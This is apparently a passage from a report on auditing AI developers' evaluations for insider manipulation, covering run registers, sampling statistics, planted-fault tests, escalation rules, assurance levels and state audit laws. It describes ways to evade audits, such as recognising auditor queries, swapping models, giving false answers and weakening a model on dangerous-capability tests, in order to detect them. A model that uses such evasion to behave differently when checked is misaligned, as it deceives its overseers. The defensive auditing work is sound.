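| Interactive proof | The model's average score is close to the claim | About 1/g² evaluations by the owner and 1/g by the auditor | That the questions are new to the model and the model stays the same |
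| Zero-knowledge proof | The published score follows from the committed model and data | Far more computing | The quality of the questions and answer keys |
| TRUCE | The model can be tested without exposing the questions | Trusted hardware or a joint calculation | The hardware or the participants, and the auditor's choice of sample |

An auditor can combine these methods. For example, a developer might commit to a private test set, reveal 10 per cent of it through NoCherry so that reviewers can judge the questions, and use an interactive proof to support the score on the rest. For a public benchmark, the evaluator only needs to publish one statement a day before the draw. Anyone with the list, the program and the beacon value can then reproduce the selection.

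## Planning an audit of a developer's evaluation procedures

A checkable draw protects one step of an evaluation. An audit of a developer's procedures also has to cover who ran the model, how many times, who marked the answers and which results the developer published. Suppose a developer carries out 60 evaluations of a new model before release, each with its own test set, and an audit team wants to know whether insiders manipulated any of them. The team could follow eight steps:

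1. Define the claims under audit.
2. Give the drawing, running, scoring and reporting to different people.
3. Have the developer register every evaluation run.
4. Fix the statistical tests and thresholds.
5. Choose which evaluations to inspect.
6. Plant faults to test the audit itself.
7. Inspect the evaluations, and escalate by written rules.
8. Publish the result.

The first four steps work best if done before the evaluations begin. A team that arrives later has to reconstruct the list of runs from old logs and billing records.

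### Defining the claims

The team should write each claim so that a record could prove it false. A claim such as "The model scored 78 per cent" should also name the model file, the question pool, the rule for drawing questions from it, the number of attempts per question, the marking rule and any exclusions.

The team should also note which result the developer would prefer. A high score helps sell a model, but on a test of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, the developer usually wants a low one. An insider manipulating that kind of test would favour hard questions, so the team should look for a surplus of them instead of a shortage.

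The main choice is how much to cover. Narrow claims take less work to check and expose fewer secrets. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, that a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance. For example, an audit of Llama 4's published leaderboard score alone would have missed Meta's 27 private variants. A good compromise is to audit a set of narrow claims plus one about completeness, such as that the 60 listed evaluations are all those run on the model between 1 March and 30 April. The completeness claim gives the auditor a reason to ask about evaluations that aren't on the list.

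### Separating the jobs

Dividing the work prevents one person from both editing the test set and seeing the model's answers:

| Job | What the person needs | What the person should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the test set | The pool and the public random value | The model's answers |
| Running the model | The questions | The answer key |
| Scoring | The answers and the key | The model's name, or permission to change the key |
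| Reporting | The scores and the full list of runs | Permission to start or delete runs |

A small developer may not have four people to spare. The most important separation is between editing the questions and seeing the answers, which takes only two people.

The developer can fill these jobs with its own staff or outsiders. Its own staff cost less and already have access to confidential material, but they may share a manager who wants a good score. Brundage and colleagues don't consider a company's internal audit department independent enough to provide credible assurance. However, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, accepts sufficiently independent internal assessors for some tests. An outsider could make the draw and keep the register at little cost, while the developer's staff run the model and score the answers.

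The auditor's independence also matters. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but that an auditor may still fear losing future work. In other industries, a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. That limit may be hard to apply in AI because there are few large developers.

### Registering every run

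Each run gets an entry in a register before it starts, with its time, purpose and operator, the hashes of the model and test set, the seed and the settings. The software later adds the score or the reason the run failed. An outsider receives a hash of the register every day, so nobody can delete an old entry without being detected.

If a developer registers only the runs it intends to publish, an insider could make trial runs in private and register only the one that went well. Developers may still prefer this approach because engineers make many short runs to find bugs, and registering them all takes work. Software can reduce that work by recording every run automatically, so that staff need to write an explanation only for runs that touch a test set.

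The register is also commercially sensitive, because a burst of runs may reveal that a release is near. The outsider can hold the hashes without seeing the entries, and the auditor can read the entries after the release.

The auditor cannot tell from a register alone whether it is complete, and has to compare it with records of computer use, as described earlier for run logs. If the register lists 60 evaluations and the computing records suggest about 75, the developer has to explain the difference. This check works poorly for small evaluations, which hardly show up in a large company's computing records.

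### Fixing the tests and thresholds

The audit team writes down its statistics, thresholds and exclusion rules before it sees any results. It should publish a hash of this plan but keep the plan itself from the developer until the records are safe, because an insider who knew the thresholds could choose splits that stay just inside them.

Registering the audit plan in advance stops auditors from hunting for something odd and then testing it, while freedom to change the scope lets them follow up what they find. Brundage and colleagues want both. Auditors can have both if they label every test added after registration as exploratory and confirm any finding on fresh data.

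Lu and colleagues, for example, froze their plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026 and logged the first change two minutes later. Some of their data already existed, including three training runs from September, so they state that the freeze locked the analysis but not the data. An audit team that has already seen some scores should acknowledge the same limit.

If the team tests 38 evaluations, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0013, but a test set with 44 hard questions (a p-value of 0.0032) would then pass. The team can use both thresholds, looking more closely at the records when a p-value is below 0.05 and reporting an anomaly only when it is below 0.0013.

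### How many evaluations to inspect

Suppose insiders manipulated 3 of the 60 evaluations. If the team inspects 38 drawn at random, it misses all three only if they are among the 22 it leaves out. The probability of that is

(22 × 21 × 20)/(60 × 59 × 58) = 0.045.

The team therefore has a 95 per cent chance of inspecting at least one of the three. With 37 inspections, the chance of missing all three would be 5.2 per cent, just above the usual limit.

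| Manipulated evaluations among 60 | Inspections for a 95 per cent chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 38 |
| 6 | 23 |
| 12 | 12 |

An auditor has to inspect nearly every evaluation to find a single manipulated one, but one may be enough for an insider if it decides whether the company can release the model.

The team should therefore deliberately select the most important evaluations for inspection. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a decision threshold. Near a threshold, a small change in the score can alter the decision, so the motive to interfere is strongest there.

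Suppose 12 of the 60 evaluations are high-stakes. The team inspects all 12 and draws 26 of the other 48 by lot, which keeps the total at 38:

| What insiders manipulated | Chance of inclusion, 38 by lot | Chance of inclusion, 12 by choice and 26 by lot |
|---|---|---|
| One high-stakes evaluation | 63 per cent | 100 per cent |
| One of the others | 63 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Three of the others | 95 per cent | 91 per cent |

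The mixed design has only a small disadvantage, and it closes the most dangerous gap. But only the random part supports a general conclusion, because results from the 12 chosen evaluations cannot be generalised to the other 48. If all 26 random inspections are clean, the team can be 95 per cent confident that insiders manipulated at most three of the 48.

A team that inspects 38 evaluations at random has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of three manipulated evaluations if it recognises every manipulated evaluation it inspects. The chance falls to 88 per cent if it recognises only 80 per cent of them.

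A quick check of all 60 evaluations can save money. Suppose comparing hashes and run counts exposes half of all manipulation, and the team then inspects 20 random evaluations in full. If three evaluations were manipulated and the quick check's results for them are independent, the team has a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. The results may not be independent, because an insider who can fool the quick check once can probably fool it three times.

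Whatever the audit design, the developer should hand over hashes of all 60 sets of records before a public draw selects the sample, so that staff cannot change the selected records without detection.

### When the developer recognises the auditor

An auditor who repeats an evaluation may have to send questions to a model on the developer's computers. The developer could recognise the questions and answer them with a different model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators usually have to announce their audits. It also mentions a study of Facebook's recommendations that drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the research.

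The developer could also switch models after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for models that make yes-or-no decisions. The paper's auditor measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. The company may replace its model afterwards, provided the new one gives the same answers to the questions the auditor already asked.

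Suppose an auditor has checked a model's decisions on 200 of 1,000 loan applicants. If the company's type of model can fit any pattern of decisions, the company could replace the model with one that gives the same 200 answers and changes any of the other 800. The auditor therefore can't infer anything about the rest from the answers already seen, and gains nothing by adapting the next question to them. Godinot and colleagues prove that no audit strategy can beat random sampling in this situation. In their experiments, models with greater capacity to fit data were also harder to audit.

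The proof covers yes-or-no decisions about two groups, assessed with measures similar to demographic parity. Deliberately choosing high-stakes evaluations to inspect could still be useful, because that choice relies on knowing the insider's motive, which the proof leaves out. The proof also does not show that random sampling is good enough. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask a model questions. For example, an auditor could record a hash of the model file and check later that the developer is still using the same file.

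Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a company that gives its auditor false answers. If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can always find answers that look both fair and believable. The auditor does better with a private set of examples whose correct answers they know. To appear fair, the company has to change some decisions, and if it changes too many, its answers will contradict the known ones.

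How much this helps depends on the examples. If the correct answers show no difference between the groups, the method cannot detect the manipulation. It works best when the answers show a large difference and the auditor tolerates few errors. In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues gave the auditor up to 5,000 examples, the difference a company could hide fell to zero for only one task, recognising whether a person was smiling.

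In AI evaluations, private questions are most useful when the developer wants a low score. If a model fails questions on dangerous chemistry that the auditor knows it can answer for ordinary users, somebody may have weakened it for the test. Private questions don't expose a developer who secretly uses a stronger model, because that model's answers are correct.

To check whether a model performs differently for auditors than for customers, the auditor can divide 800 questions at random, send half through the official audit channel and half through ordinary customer accounts, and compare the scores. If the model answers about 75 per cent correctly, this test will reliably detect a gap of about nine percentage points. The audit agreement has to permit these accounts, since developers may suspend users who appear to be probing a model.

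### Planting faults to test the audit

An audit that finds no manipulation is reassuring only if it would probably have detected any that had occurred. To test this, someone outside the audit team can give the team copies of the records with planted faults, such as swapped questions, an altered answer key or a missing run. They should also include untouched copies and copies with properly documented corrections, to measure how often the team raises false alarms.

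Lu and colleagues tested their own software, EvalLever, in this way. It checks how much a comparison between models depends on scoring choices, such as the version of the answer key. Their test covered 675 scenarios with five kinds of fault. EvalLever detected every fault and raised no false alarms on 330 legitimate variants, so its true false-alarm rate on such variants is probably below 1.15 per cent.

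However, EvalLever missed one of its targets, locating 98.19 per cent of the faults when Lu and colleagues had set a goal in advance of at least 99 per cent. Even this small shortfall matters in an audit for manipulation, because an auditor who traces a fault to the wrong place may suspect the wrong person. Human checkers had a similar difficulty with a sample of faulty model outputs. A second checker recognised all 50 as faulty, but the two checkers agreed on the exact type in only 14 of 21 cases.

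They also varied the size of a fault. Deleting 1 per cent of one group of a model's predictions changed the measured result by 0.004, and larger deletions changed it more. A sham change left the counts unchanged. An audit team could likewise swap 1, 5 and 15 questions to find out how small a change it can detect.

These results don't show that EvalLever can catch an insider, because it looks for scoring errors, while an insider may search through seeds or delete a run. A team that wants to catch that kind of manipulation has to plant examples of it and check whether the audit finds them.

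The main drawback of testing inspectors with planted faults is the time it takes. If a team finds all 20 planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It would have to find all of 59 planted faults to bring that upper limit below 5 per cent. Inspectors should not know which faults are planted, but a third party should hold the list and check it before anyone makes an accusation.

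### Rules for escalation

The team should decide in advance what each finding leads to:

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| A mismatch that the old software version reproduces | Record the cause and continue |
| An unexplained mismatch or a p-value below 0.05 | Examine all records of that evaluation and score the model on a fresh draw |
| An unregistered run or a missing file | Inspect every evaluation by the same team |
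| Signs that someone changed a result on purpose | Inspect all 60, and report to directors who have no role in the evaluations |

Automatic rules make it harder for a developer to talk the auditor out of an inspection. But they also make the team investigate harmless errors, which costs money and puts innocent staff under suspicion. A sensible compromise is to let the lead auditor skip a step only if they give written reasons in the report. The conclusion can then use the four grades, from anomaly to person responsible.

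The developer may also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion about anything a company withholds without adequate justification. Some refusals are justified, since privacy law or export controls can limit who may see certain data. A mediator should settle such disputes quickly so that they do not become a way to delay the audit. An unexplained refusal means the auditor cannot confirm the claim, but it does not prove manipulation.

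### What to publish

Publishing the full audit report lets other experts check the audit, but it can expose trade secrets or dangerous test questions. Publishing only a summary avoids that risk, but a company could write a flattering one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, while the public receives a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

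At a minimum, the public summary should give the number of evaluations in the register, how many the team chose to inspect, how many it inspected after random selection, how many failed, and where the developer refused access. These details reveal little confidential information. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft and add a reply, but should agree before the audit starts that the summary will be published whatever the result.

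### Access and assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | What it means for manipulated evaluations | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of queries to the model, and limited internal information | The auditor largely accepts the company's account | $300,000 to $600,000 |
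| AAL-2 | Months of access to internal documents, samples of logs, computing records and staff | The auditor repeats some evaluations and can detect cherry-picking, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of access to all models, detailed logs and any relevant decision | The auditor can detect most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The auditor can detect deliberate deception, unless the method is completely new | Several million dollars a year |

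In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" described only AAL-1, the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels, as achievable immediately. It projected that AAL-2 would become possible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The plan above needs at least AAL-2 because the auditors have to see logs and repeat evaluations. At that level, they assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so AAL-2 suits a case where one employee may have manipulated a score and management wants to find out. If management itself is under suspicion, the auditors need AAL-3 or AAL-4 access.

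The Frontier Model Forum describes a narrower role for outsiders, who can confirm a developer's tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when and how deeply to involve them, and gives them only the information they need. The Forum's report explicitly excludes wider auditing and compliance with regulations.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test often reveals programming mistakes or biased scoring. But an assessor who repeats only the tests the developer hands over cannot tell how many others the developer ran.

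### What the law requires

Of the three American states that have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, only Illinois requires independent audits. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

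Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Every year, an independent auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assess the developer's internal controls and identify material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state.

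That list does not require the auditor to rerun a split or count discarded runs. However, the act requires developers to follow their own published safety framework, so if a developer promises in its framework to register every run, the auditor would have grounds to check the register.

California and New York also require safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit. Akerman adds that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

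Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier text of the act that included an annual audit and a duty to keep safety documents for five years. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act has no third-party audit. According to JD Supra, the earlier text also required developers to record and keep specific test results, but an auditor should check the amended act before relying on that duty. The state's Department of Financial Services may yet add requirements, since it has broad rulemaking power under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

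For now, an auditor who wants a complete register of runs should put it in the contract.

### Developers' objections

An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and developers object to the expense. That is a lot for a start-up, but $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for the Illinois audit duty. Smaller developers could start with the register and a public draw, which cost far less.

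A more serious worry is that auditors could leak a model or its training data. Secure rooms and company-owned laptops reduce this risk but do not remove it. Brundage and colleagues also mention a system that lets an outsider test a model while protecting both sides' secrets, but researchers have tried it only on small systems. Most of the checks in this plan require only hashes, question lists, logs and saved answers, not the model. The auditor can therefore accept the rule of minimum access for the model while insisting on complete evaluation records.

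The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI models do not always give the same answer twice, so repeating an honest test may produce a different score. The auditor can avoid this problem by rescoring the saved answers, which should give exactly the original score if the marking follows a fixed rule. For a new run on 200 questions, with an expected score of 75 per cent, randomness in the answers gives the difference between two runs a standard deviation of at most about 4.3 percentage points. The auditor should treat a gap of two points as normal and investigate one of 15.

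Developers also complain that there are too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. Brundage and colleagues accept both points. The lack of standards matters most when judging whether a model is dangerous. It matters less when checking a draw, because the questions either match the published rule or do not.

Finally, an honest report can create legal risk. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in court. The Illinois act offers some protection by exempting certain information from public-records requests and giving private parties no right to sue under it, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But it still allows civil penalties, and some developers may respond by keeping fewer records. The audit agreement should therefore treat a missing record as a failed check, so that developers are never safer without records.
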